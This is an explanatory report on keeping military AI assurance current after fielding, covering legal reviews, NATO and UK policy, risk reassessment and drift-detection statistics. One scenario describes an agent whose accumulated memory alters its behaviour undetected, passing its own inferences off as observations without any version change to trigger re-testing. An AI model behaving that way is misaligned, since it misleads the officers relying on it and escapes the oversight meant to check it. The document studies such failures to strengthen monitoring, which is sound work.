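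Retirement gets little attention. The directive applies until disposal, its security rules extend to disposal, and planning should cover obsolete hardware, software and data. It doesn't specify the conditions under which a system must be retired or what happens to the model, its training footage or any copies that allies hold. The discussion tool *Principles into Practice* lists decommissioning as a separate stage, but in equally general terms.

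In 2026 the UK's Defence AI Centre published a handbook on applying the directive. *AI and Defence*, a law firm's article by Whittaker, describes the handbook's templates for model cards, which are short records of a model's purpose, performance and limits that teams keep up to date. System cards record the risks and environment of the whole deployed system. The camera swap belongs on the system card because the model has not changed. The handbook's material on law and ethics was still in development when Whittaker wrote the article.

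### NATO and European guidance

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for military AI in 2021. Under the principle of reliability, members should test and assure each use of AI throughout its life cycle. Under governability, they should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with these. But NATO's principles are a political commitment, and members decide for themselves who owns the risk, what triggers a reassessment and when to retire a system.

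A certification standard could be more exact, and NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing one when the British ministry issued JSP 936. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) has also sent NATO commands a practical, non-binding AI handbook.

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments develop military equipment together, published a white paper on trustworthy defence AI in 2025. The paper, too, is advice, and the agency cannot make a national army reassess, re-test or retire an AI system. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

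Because of that exclusion, the Act's useful definition of a "substantial modification" does not apply to military systems. A high-risk civilian system that undergoes such a modification needs a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change and included it in the original assessment. A program office could copy this rule by approving some changes in advance, such as retraining on more farmland footage from the same camera, and sending all others to the testers.

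### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The Lieber Institute's article of the same name calls it "non-legally binding guidelines". Endorsing states should subject the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance", within well-defined uses and "across their entire life-cycles". They should also use "processes such as monitoring" to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded" in "self-learning or continuously updating" systems.

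Like Directive 3000.09, the sentence on updating systems protects critical safety features, which may not include how many vehicles a model finds. It also covers only "continuously updating" systems, which probably excludes a model that developers retrain twice a year. The general sentence includes effectiveness and applies throughout a system's life, but it lets each state decide what testing is appropriate.

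The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced three non-binding documents. The *Call to Action* from The Hague in 2023 warned that armed forces could cause harm by adopting AI before enough research, testing and assurance, or fall behind by adopting it too late. The *Blueprint for Action* from Seoul in 2024 is more specific about what happens after fielding, since it mentions continuous monitoring as well as testing and national oversight. However, the states committed only to discussing these measures further.

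In February 2026 the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, produced *Pathways to Action*, whose principles include risk assessment and robust testing. About 60 states had backed each of the earlier documents. This time 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. REAIM is therefore little help to a government that wants to show that other major powers have promised to re-test their systems.

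### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks cover far fewer systems, but they could eventually lead to binding rules. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, characterizes these weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks, even if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand.

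The characterization is close to the US definition of an autonomous weapon, so it covers the drone that picks its own targets. It doesn't cover the drone that waits for an operator to choose or the unarmed system that finds vehicles.

The experts have since replaced that draft with a final report, which they adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 without deciding what kind of instrument should contain its elements. Their chair presented the report to a United Nations preparatory committee. Human Rights Watch says in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report does not fully reflect the progress made but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. Lawyers are less sure how much the states agree on. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

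Testing was disputed during the drafting. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to a paragraph on tests that use "realistic simulations". It argued that such tests can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave but are unreliable for more complex ones. This is a good argument against relying on simulation alone. A simulated road has dust only if a programmer adds it, and that dust may differ from real dust in ways that affect the model. But simulation still makes it easy to rerun thousands of old cases after an update, which can reveal failures before anyone flies the drone.

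The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

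The conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. So the talks do not yet oblige anyone to re-test a weapon, and even a protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

### When a changed weapon counts as new

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a legal review before a weapon enters service. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The rule binds more than 170 states, including the United Kingdom, Russia and China. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Each state chooses its own procedure, and none has to publish the results.

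Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target. For a drone that attacks vehicles on its own, the last question is the difficult one, and the answer depends on the kind of mistake the drone makes. Attacking a farmer's tractor that the model misclassified as a truck may well breach the law of war, but missing a truck does not. An update could therefore make the drone less useful without changing its legal position, or it could help the drone find more trucks but also cause it to hit more tractors, which could weaken its legal position.

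Article 36 does not define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s 2006 guide to weapon reviews covers weapons modified in a way that alters their function, but the same list item also covers any weapon that has passed a review and is "subsequently modified". Lawyers can therefore cite the guide to argue either that only modifications that alter a weapon's function require a new review or that any modification does.

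Taken literally, the wide rule requires a new review after every update. There is a good technical argument for this, because a small change to a trained model can alter its behaviour where nobody expects it, so nobody can safely call an update minor before examining it. But a weapon with weekly software updates would need 52 reviews a year, many of them for security patches unrelated to targets. Under that workload, lawyers might start approving updates without reading the evidence, or units might delay patches to avoid waiting for a review.

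The narrow rule requires a review only when a change affects what the weapon does or the effects it has. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, similarly says that significant changes need a new review. This saves a lot of work and fits the purpose of the law, which is concerned with what a weapon does to people. For a trained model, though, the rule is partly circular, because someone has to test the update for changed effects before a lawyer can say whether it needs a review. If the legal office instead relies on a supplier's note that promises "improved performance", it may never review an update that makes the model confuse tractors with trucks.

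Others want the review to continue through service. Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, has argued for reviews that follow a weapon's functions from early design into use. The IEEE group similarly listed the evaluation of legal concerns among the activities that continue through every stage of a system's life. The argument is that a legal finding rests on facts that change, such as the terrain and the error rate. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol ties the finding to the normal use that the state anticipates when it evaluates the weapon. If the army later uses the weapon in another way, the finding no longer covers that use.

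The objection to continuing review is that Article 36 covers study, development, acquisition and adoption, which all happen before or as a weapon enters service. A state can therefore reasonably deny that the article requires anything later, though a supporter could reply that a state "adopts" each new version. Continuing review also has a practical weakness, because a lawyer may attend every meeting without anyone ever having to approve or reject the system.

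The running example shows how far apart these positions are. Suppose the model runs on a drone that attacks vehicles on its own, and that lawyers first approved it for farmland:

| Change | Review after every update | Review only if function or effects change | Review continues through service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the dusty region | No review, because nobody has modified the weapon | Unclear: same function, but perhaps more wrong targets | Yes, because the finding assumed farmland |
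| New camera | Yes, if hardware changes count as updates | Only if tests show different behaviour | Lawyers check the new test results against the original finding |
| Supplier's updated model | Yes | Only if tests show different behaviour | Lawyers check the new test results against the original finding |

The rule that sounds strictest does not cover the move to the dusty region, which may be the most dangerous of the three changes. The narrow rule can cover the camera change and the model update, but only if someone has already re-tested the drone for other reasons.

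A combination would probably work best. At the first review, lawyers would write down the terrain, sensor and target types that their approval assumes, along with the highest acceptable rate of wrong targets. Testers and operators would check that the weapon stayed within those limits and send it back to the lawyers if it did not. The first flight over dusty roads would need another legal review, but a security patch that passed its regression tests would not. This would not settle what Article 36 requires, but the article does not prevent a state from doing it.

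Current British policy is less definite. Under JSP 936, staff must seek legal advice at the start of an AI project and at "any relevant stages" later. The UK Ministry of Defence does not say that retraining, new hardware or a new region always counts as a relevant stage.

### Whether decision-support software needs a legal review

The ordinary vehicle finder only marks video for an analyst, so Article 36 may not apply to it. On a narrow view, it is not a weapon because it cannot hurt anyone, and lawyers should instead review the gun or missile that a commander later uses. Its supporters can point out that radios, maps and weather forecasts also influence attacks, and that no state could review them all.

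But the article also covers means and methods of warfare. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that these can include AI tools that support decisions about attacks. The argument is strongest where the software largely determines what a commander attacks. If analysts see only the frames a model marks and have 20 seconds for each, a model that mistakes tractors for trucks will shape the target list even though a person approves every entry. A map doesn't propose targets. The argument is much weaker for a model that plans fuel deliveries.

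A state can avoid the dispute by reviewing such software as a matter of policy. Under the Political Declaration, states should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI, not only their weapons, within the law. JSP 936 also covers decision-support tools, so in Britain the vehicle finder needs legal advice and an ethical risk assessment whatever the correct reading of Article 36.

The law applies to each attack even when a system has had no legal review. Article 57 of the same protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A commander who learns that the vehicle finder marks tractors as trucks on dusty roads therefore can't rely on its marks alone there.

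## Why old test results stop applying, and how a risk assessment is kept current

Most of these rules depend on error rates that testers measured before the system entered service. A commander or lawyer can use such a rate only while it still holds for the system troops are using. The vehicle finder's rate of 90 in 100 applies today only if the model, camera, landscape and counting method match those in the test.

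*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides the grounds for confidence in a system into a claim, evidence and an argument, which together make up an assurance case. The claim states what must be true for the system to be acceptable, for example that it finds at least 85 of every 100 vehicles on a given route. The evidence is what testers observed. The argument explains why observations under test conditions support a claim about performance in service. After the vehicle finder moves to the dusty region, its file still contains a clear claim and an accurate test report. But the argument no longer holds, because there is no reason to think that flights over farmland predict results in dust, and checking that the documents are in place will not reveal this.

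With much other equipment, engineers can use physics to predict performance between tested conditions. If they have flown an aircraft at 300 and 400 knots, they can calculate fairly well how it behaves at 350. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the DoD's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, explains that machine learning has no underlying theory of this kind, and that small differences in input can change the output chaotically. So even if testers had tried the vehicle finder in clean air and in thick dust, they couldn't be sure that its results in thin dust would fall in between.

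The same office goes too far in calling fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that most AI models of the time did not learn by themselves in the field. But even a fixed model's test results can go out of date when something other than the model changes.

### How the match fails

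Sometimes only the inputs change. Take a second invented detector, with rounder numbers than the vehicle finder. It finds 95% of vehicles in clear air and 70% in dust. If *d* is the share of vehicles that appear in dust, then

overall rate = 0.95 × (1 − *d*) + 0.70 × *d*

For every 1,000 vehicles, this gives:

| Share in dust | Found in clear air | Found in dust | Found in all | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
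| 10% | 855 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 925 (92.5%) | 75 |
| 60% | 380 of 400 | 420 of 600 | 800 (80%) | 200 |

Misses rise from 75 to 200 even though the model, camera and software are the same. The original rates, 95% and 70%, are still correct, but their average has changed because the mix of weather has changed.

A program office can redo this sum as soon as it knows how much dust to expect, provided it kept the results for each condition and not just the overall 92.5%. The sum assumes that the new region's dust affects the model as the dust in the test did. It also relies heavily on a small part of the old test. If that test had 1,000 vehicles, only 100 were in dust, so chance alone could put the 70% off by about 9 points either way. An error of that size moves the overall rate by less than one point when 10% of vehicles are in dust, but by more than five when 60% are.

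The amount of traffic matters too, because it changes the share of the vehicle finder's marks that are wrong. Suppose the finder wrongly marks five objects an hour however busy the road is. On a road with 100 military vehicles an hour, it makes 90 correct marks and 5 wrong ones, so one mark in 19 is wrong. On a road with 10 vehicles an hour, it makes 9 correct marks and 5 wrong ones, so more than a third are wrong. It finds 90% of vehicles on both roads, so if analysts on the quiet road stop trusting the finder, they won't find the reason in a test report that gives only that percentage.

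New inputs don't always make results worse. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a shift in the data may leave operation safe but invalidate the calibration behind a threshold. For example, the vehicle finder might give each mark a confidence score and show analysts only marks above 0.6, because nine in ten of those were right over farmland. In the dry region, marks above 0.6 may be right just as often, or much less often, so analysts can't rely on the threshold there until someone checks.

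Concept drift, a change in the correct answers, is harder to spot because the video looks the same as before. Suppose the vehicle finder marks 900 of 1,000 military vehicles, and the army then decides to count armed pickups too. That adds 250 vehicles, of which the model marks only 25, so its detection rate falls from 90% to 74% (925 of 1,250). Checking image contrast would not reveal the problem, and reweighting the old results would not fix it, because the old labels follow the old rule. People have to relabel the footage, though that is usually cheaper than flying again.

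The system itself can also change, even without an update. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists worn sensors, failing actuators, material fatigue and models that learn in service as sources of drift. Sand can scratch a camera lens so gradually that the video looks no different from one day to the next. Retraining, by contrast, changes a model suddenly. The National Academies committee expected models to improve overall as they took in more operational data, but it warned that corrupted or deliberately poisoned data could make them significantly worse, especially if nobody detected it.

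Test results can also stop applying because operators change how they work. Suppose analysts at first watched the unmarked video too and caught half of what the model missed, so that analysts and model together found 95 of every 100 vehicles. After six quiet months, the analysts look only at the marks, and together they find 90. Richard and colleagues cite research in which operators paid less attention as automation became more reliable. They also note that operators approve more of a system's suggestions both when it improves and when approval becomes routine. A program office therefore can't tell from the log alone which of these caused a fall in the rejection rate.

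Enemies adapt on purpose. If truck crews work out that the drones miss vehicles parked under trees, they will park there, and a condition that made up 5% of the test may make up half of the real cases. The arithmetic is the same as for dust, but unlike dust, an enemy looks for the system's weak spots, so an average weighted by last year's traffic will tend to be too optimistic.

### What 240 test practices take for granted

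For the vehicle finder, most of these changes leave a trace that someone could record, such as a new region or part number, but AI agents can change without leaving one. Richard and colleagues examined how well existing methods can test agents that help commanders plan and direct forces.

The study screened 26 documents on testing, assuring or certifying AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly official publications from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 practices from them. A practice counted only if the source described a distinct activity in enough detail to show what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. The study then identified what each method assumes about the system under test, including an assumption only if the description stated or directly implied it. It compared these assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as persistent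 memory and the ability to choose their own sources. About a dozen interviews in July and August 2026 helped with interpreting the documents.

Eight assumptions came out of this, and the authors concluded that agents weaken all of them. The examples in the last column come mostly from their own scenarios:

| Assumption | What testers rely on | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort possible actions into classes and try a few from each | Two unit transfers look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
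| Known inputs | They can list in advance what the system will receive | The agent decides which sensors to query |
| Fixed connections | The set of tools and platforms stays as it was before deployment | An ally's system joins the network |
| Repeatability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | Early differences carry forward, so two staffs get different plans from the same inputs |
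| Evidence currency | Results hold until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the version stays the same |
| Stable objective | The goal in the test is the goal in use | The agent reorders priorities, perhaps because it misread the commander's intent |
| Composability | Results for the parts predict results for the whole | Three subagents produce sound plans that assume different timetables |
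| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Proposals arrive faster than officers can check them |

Evidence currency matters most for the work that follows fielding, because the usual routine of testing, freezing and re-testing after a change depends on it. The routine works well enough for the vehicle finder, provided the technician reports the new camera. It fails in one of the paper's scenarios, where an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and hands it from one watch to the next. The agent passes on its own inferences together with the observations and doesn't mark which is which.

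Suppose that the agent classifies a weak radar contact as a fishing boat one night and saves that inference to memory. The morning officer sees a fishing boat on the screen. Because the agent already has an answer saved, it doesn't check the contact with another sensor. After a month it may hold thousands of such notes, none of which existed when testers examined it. The model, the software and the list of tools are still as tested, so the configuration record is accurate and no rule requires a re-test. Wiping the memory every morning would restore the system that the testers examined, but the navy wanted the agent largely for its memory.

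A frozen copy of the agent could replace the missing trigger. The program office keeps a copy with the original model, settings and starting memory, and occasionally gives it a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent received. Since agents vary from run to run, testers first run the copy twice on the same inputs to see how often its answers differ. If they differ on 12 of 200 inputs, and the fielded agent differs from the copy on 15, run-to-run variation probably explains the difference. If the fielded agent differs from the copy on 60, its behavior has changed. The comparison can't show which answers are right, because the fielded agent may have learned something true about local shipping, so people still have to review the 60 cases.

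The agent is also awkward to repair. Deleting the note about the fishing boat leaves in place any summaries and copies that other agents made from it. Restoring last month's memory removes them all, but also erases everything useful the agent has learned since. The vehicle finder does not have this problem because technicians can reinstall its earlier version from a file.

The number 240 reflects how widely Richard and colleagues read, not how many tests failed, and they ran no agents. They found their interviewees through personal contacts, and they say that classified programs or informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. Still, their argument that test evidence can go out of date doesn't need a large sample, because if memory can change what an agent does, a rule that reacts only to declared version changes will miss some changes in behaviour. They also cite an experiment by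 Dabas and colleagues (2026), who used an agent without memory as a control and traced differences in behaviour to accumulated memory. Nobody yet knows how large a change in behaviour should trigger a re-test, and Richard and colleagues name this as a main unresolved issue.

### Repeating the risk assessment

A failed match means that officials know less about the system than they would assume from the file. They decide separately, in the risk assessment, whether troops should stop using it. Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the DoD's AI office and two research organizations, set out a process with three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. During the last phase, officials must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk.

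Their top-level claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". If the vehicle finder's scope is farmland, the claim remains true after the move, but it no longer covers anything the unit is doing. An office has to check first whether the system is still in scope, because it could otherwise find that the claim still holds and miss that it no longer applies.

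The framework leaves others to choose the risk method, assign the roles and set the acceptable levels of risk, and by its own account it needs more detail before practical use. The Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), provides some of that detail. It remains current in a lightly changed edition, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). An assessment of the vehicle finder after the move, based on the framework and the standard, might go as follows. The numbers and ratings are invented.

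The assessors should **list the hazards**, which are conditions that can lead to harm. They should start from the dusty roads and what the unit now does there, and look at the old list only afterwards, because reading it first would steer them towards the old problems. They need the analysts to take part. Suppose they list three hazards: an approaching vehicle that nobody notices, a tractor that goes onto a target list as a truck, and more false marks than the analysts can handle.

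**Rate severity and likelihood.** The severity of the first hazard is unchanged, since an unseen vehicle can lead to an ambush in either region. For likelihood, it helps to separate the model's failure from the harm, as Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, does. For a single kind of failure, the expected loss is

P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity of that harm

Over farmland, the model misses 100 of every 1,000 vehicles and analysts notice 60 of those by other means, so 40 get past everyone. In dust the model misses 300. Dust also hides vehicles from people, so analysts now notice only 40% of the misses, or 120, and 180 vehicles get past everyone. The model's misses have tripled, but unseen vehicles have gone up four and a half times, because the same dust weakened both the model and the safeguard. An assessor who carried over the old 60% would have estimated 120. Srivastava's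 rule for this is to credit a safeguard only when someone has shown that it works under realistic failure. (Srivastava offers the whole method as an untested proposal and warns against turning harms that have no natural unit, such as lost trust, into numbers to average.)

**Each entry should record the evidence and its limits.** The standard defines event risk as the risk of a hazard for a specified hardware and software configuration, and the same precision is useful here. The entry for missed vehicles should give the model version, the camera, the region, the dates and the number of vehicles that analysts counted by hand. It should also state what the count leaves out, such as night flights. If nobody has tested tractors in dust, the entry should read "not tested", even though it is easy to copy across an old rating of "unlikely".

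**An official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.** The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. That decision covers only the risk as described at the time, so the official who accepted 40 unseen vehicles per 1,000 has not accepted 180. The assessors first look for ways to reduce the risk, such as the commander's order that analysts watch the dusty roads themselves. They then take the remaining risk to an official with enough authority for the new level, who may accept it, limit the system's use or refuse.

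A risk assessment should include conditions under which its claims expire. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), which deals with agents, these conditions should specify which kinds of change invalidate a claim, which signals are sufficient warning, and how much testing must follow. Richard and colleagues also want each condition to have an owner. Without one, everyone who sees a warning may assume that somebody else will deal with it.

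The finished assessment could fit on one page:

| Hazard | Over farmland | After the move | Evidence and its limits | Decision | Decision expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices an approaching vehicle | Severe, unlikely | Severe, likely | Hand count in dust; daytime only | Accept while analysts watch the dusty roads themselves | After eight weeks, or when the new camera arrives |
| A tractor goes onto a target list as a truck | Severe, unlikely | Severe, not tested | None in dust | Refuse: no target may rest on a mark from these roads | When testers have tried tractors in dust |
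| False marks swamp analysts | Moderate, unlikely | Moderate, likely | Three weeks of rejection logs | Accept | When analysts reject more than one mark in three |

The deadline is eight weeks because the order to watch the roads takes a lot of staff time, and people will quietly stop following it. The program office is responsible for that deadline, and the senior analyst is responsible for the count of rejected marks.

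Most real files are longer than a page, and the structure of an assurance case helps engineers find which parts a change affects. They often draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the evidence below it, so they can follow the links from whatever changed. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method called ReASSURE, in which engineers identify the affected parts of the case and use cost estimates made in advance to decide which evidence to renew first. Srivastava proposes labelling every piece of evidence with its configuration, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only part of the file.

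That works well for the camera swap, where the results on finding vehicles need renewal but the tests of the encrypted data link don't. It saves less effort when a model is retrained, because new weights could alter any of the detection results. The safe default is then to reopen all of those results and keep only the evidence that doesn't involve the model.

Some assumptions in the case can also be monitored directly. A literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), gives the example of SMIRK, an automotive system whose developers combined a safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike the training data. The safety case assumes that inputs will resemble the training data, and the monitor checks that assumption on the road. But this kind of monitor covers only one of the ways a match can fail. On the vehicle finder, it might flag the dust, but it would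 not flag the change in the army's rule on pickups.

### Dates, events and measurements

Suppose a change cuts the vehicle finder's detection rate from 90% to 70%, and 200 military vehicles pass each week. The system then misses 40 more vehicles a week. If it is re-tested only once a year and the change can come at any time, the drop goes unnoticed for an average of 26 weeks, which means 1,040 extra misses. Quarterly re-tests reduce the average to six and a half weeks and 260 extra misses, but require four times as much testing.

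Now suppose instead that the office re-tests whenever someone reports a change, and keeps the annual test as a backstop. If people report three changes in four, the average delay is again six and a half weeks, because one change in four waits 26 weeks and the rest don't wait at all. With two changes a year, that takes about two and a half tests instead of four. On these numbers, event-based renewal gives the same average protection for less work. But the unlucky case is worse, since an unreported change can wait for up to a year, while quarterly testing never leaves one for more than 13 weeks. (All of this assumes that testing is immediate and always finds the problem, which is generous to both schemes.)

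Under measurement-based renewal, the office re-tests when a figure from the field, such as the share of vehicles the system finds in hand-checked video, drops below a set level. No one has to report an event. How soon the office re-tests depends mostly on how much video people check. An agent with memory needs a date or a measurement to trigger re-testing, because no one would report a month of accumulated notes as an event, which makes event triggers close to useless.

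The default when nobody acts matters as much as the choice of trigger. For security authorizations, *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide from the software company Rise8, follows the national standard and recommends a set frequency of review instead of a termination date. That suits an office that keeps up with its reviews. If an office falls behind, a missed review may leave the system running as before, while a missed termination date leaves it without permission to run, which somebody will notice quickly. An expiry condition is meant to keep the older default, so that the evidence stops counting unless someone renews it.

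Under that default, a system could go out of use because a tester was ill, which could leave a unit worse off than if it had kept using the system with slightly old test evidence. Expiry therefore works better if it first restricts how the system is used, for example by requiring analysts to watch all the video, and leads to withdrawal only later.

### The paperwork objection

Renewing a risk assessment can become little more than signing forms. For example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case that described it as safe, but on 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

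Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the Nimrod's safety case as "paper safety". The ministry had outsourced it to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, with 40% of the risks still open or poorly controlled, including the one that proved fatal.

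He listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, including that they were too long, gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as they were designed, ignoring wear. They also set out to argue that the equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance. Little research counters these criticisms. Sujan (2016) reports the criticism that safety cases encourage a tick-box approach, and cites studies suggesting a lack of evidence that they work as a tool for regulators.

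Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases sat on shelves once written and were "in no real sense 'living' documents", so the Nimrod case doesn't show that frequent renewal causes paperwork. Someone needed to go back to the aircraft and look at the pipes. He also recommended keeping safety cases, renamed "risk cases", provided that they were short, easy to understand and written in-house.

Frequent updates can still overwhelm the people doing the assessments. Suppose a full reassessment of the vehicle finder takes 15 working days and the supplier sends 26 updates a year. Fully reassessing every update would take 390 days, nearly two people's work for a year, and they would soon start copying earlier answers. If 20 of the updates are security patches that need only a one-day regression run, and the other 6 affect the model or the camera and need a full reassessment, the total falls to 110 days.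 This reduction depends on someone sorting the updates honestly, so the person who calls an update minor shouldn't be the one who would otherwise have to do the full reassessment.

Renewing a risk assessment is useful if it includes an observation that could have revealed a problem. An official who signs the old assessment again because nobody has complained has learned almost nothing. Two hours of hand-checked video from last week would be a better basis for renewal than a new 80-page report, because the check might show that the system detects only 70 of 100 vehicles.

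Haddon-Cave also wanted front-line operators and maintainers to have a major role in writing and maintaining risk cases. For the vehicle finder, the camera technician would help the assessors list what would invalidate the test, and would then know that a new camera is on the list.

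## How monitoring detects a decline, and how much data it needs

Two hours of hand-checked video is often enough to show that the vehicle finder's detection rate has fallen from 90% to 70%. At the same rate of checking, confirming a fall of two or three percentage points could take a year. Program offices therefore also collect signals that take less work than hand counts, though each is incomplete.

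### Five signals

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Dust, a new camera, a dirty lens | Whether more vehicles went undetected; a change in what counts as a military vehicle |
| Model confidence | Frames that the model finds hard, if its scores drop on them | Mistakes made with a high score |
| Outputs checked against the truth | The real rate of missed vehicles and wrong marks | Anything outside the sample; recent changes, if the truth arrives late |
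| Operator overrides | More wrong marks | Missed vehicles; wrong marks that analysts let through |
| Actions taken | Marks used for an unapproved purpose, patrols sent to empty roads | The cause of the error; errors that nobody acted on |

The inputs are the easiest signal to collect, but they can change without making the model less accurate. For example, winter light lowers the contrast of every frame, but a model trained on footage from all seasons may find as many trucks as before. According to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), tests on inputs don't measure performance, so their alarms can lead to needless retraining.

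Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same if the right answers change, as when the army starts counting armed pickups. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested several detectors on simulated data streams. One that monitored only the inputs detected a change in them within 1,000 cases but missed every change in the relation between the inputs and the right answers. Detectors that track a model's errors can respond to both kinds of change but don't distinguish between them.

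Operator overrides are cheap to log, and Richard and colleagues want militaries to record the reasons for each rejection too. To find out whether a falling rejection rate means a better model or less careful analysts, the program office could plant a few clips with marks it knows to be wrong. If analysts reject nine of ten planted marks in January and five of ten in June, their attention has slipped. (Someone has to remove the planted marks before they reach a target list.)

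### A test for changed inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to compare two sets of measurements. It handles one property at a time, such as the contrast of a frame on a scale from 0 to 1:

*D* = the largest value of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| over all *x*

Here *x* is a contrast level, *F*(*x*) is the share of frames from the acceptance test with contrast at or below *x*, and *G*(*x*) is the same share for recent frames. *D* is therefore the widest gap between the two. The monitor raises an alarm when

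*D* > 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) / (*n* × *m*))

where *n* and *m* are the numbers of old and recent frames, and 1.36 is the constant for a false-alarm rate of about 5%. With 200 frames of each, the limit is 0.136. If 30% of the old frames have a contrast of 0.4 or less and 55% of the recent ones do, *D* is at least 0.25, well over the limit.

The frames have to be independent. Two hundred consecutive frames of one road are nearly identical, so the office should take frames minutes apart and from several flights.

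*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often five such tests raise false alarms. The study simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset of income records, with no change in the data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on fewer than one of the 30 days on average. The population stability index, a popular measure that compares histograms, raised alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two days with 200. Fifty records spread over ten histogram bars leave about five per bar, so chance alone changes the bars' heights a lot. A third test, maximum mean discrepancy, gave very few false alarms but detected almost none of the changes Singh introduced.

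Singh also concludes that a stricter threshold, adjusted for the number of properties tested, cut false alarms substantially. The study's detailed counts don't support this, because they are identical with and without the adjustment. The batch sizes are only a rough guide for drone video, because income records are very different from video.

### How many verified cases a decline takes

In a hand count, each military vehicle that an analyst sees in the video, marked or not, is one verified case.

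Let *p*₀ be the old success rate and *p*₁ the lower rate that the office wants to catch. The office accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of an alarm if the rate really has fallen to *p*₁. Only a fall matters, so the test is one-sided. The usual normal approximation then gives the number of cases *n*:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.282 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

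The constants 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 90%. The detector in the earlier dust example found 92.5% of vehicles when one in ten was in dust. If analysts verify 20 cases a week:

| Success rate falls from 92.5% to | Verified cases needed | Time at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 21 | one week |
| 80% | about 58 | three weeks |
| 85% | about 142 | seven weeks |
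| 90% | about 1,070 | a year |

The fall to 90% is a fifth as large as the fall to 80%, but detecting it takes about 18 times as many cases, because *n* grows roughly with the square of the precision required. On a road with ten military vehicles an hour, 20 cases take two hours of video. An office that wanted to catch the fall to 90% within three months would need about 82 cases a week, or just over eight hours of video. It may reasonably decide that a fall of 2.5 points isn't worth a full working day every week, but it should record that decision in the risk assessment.

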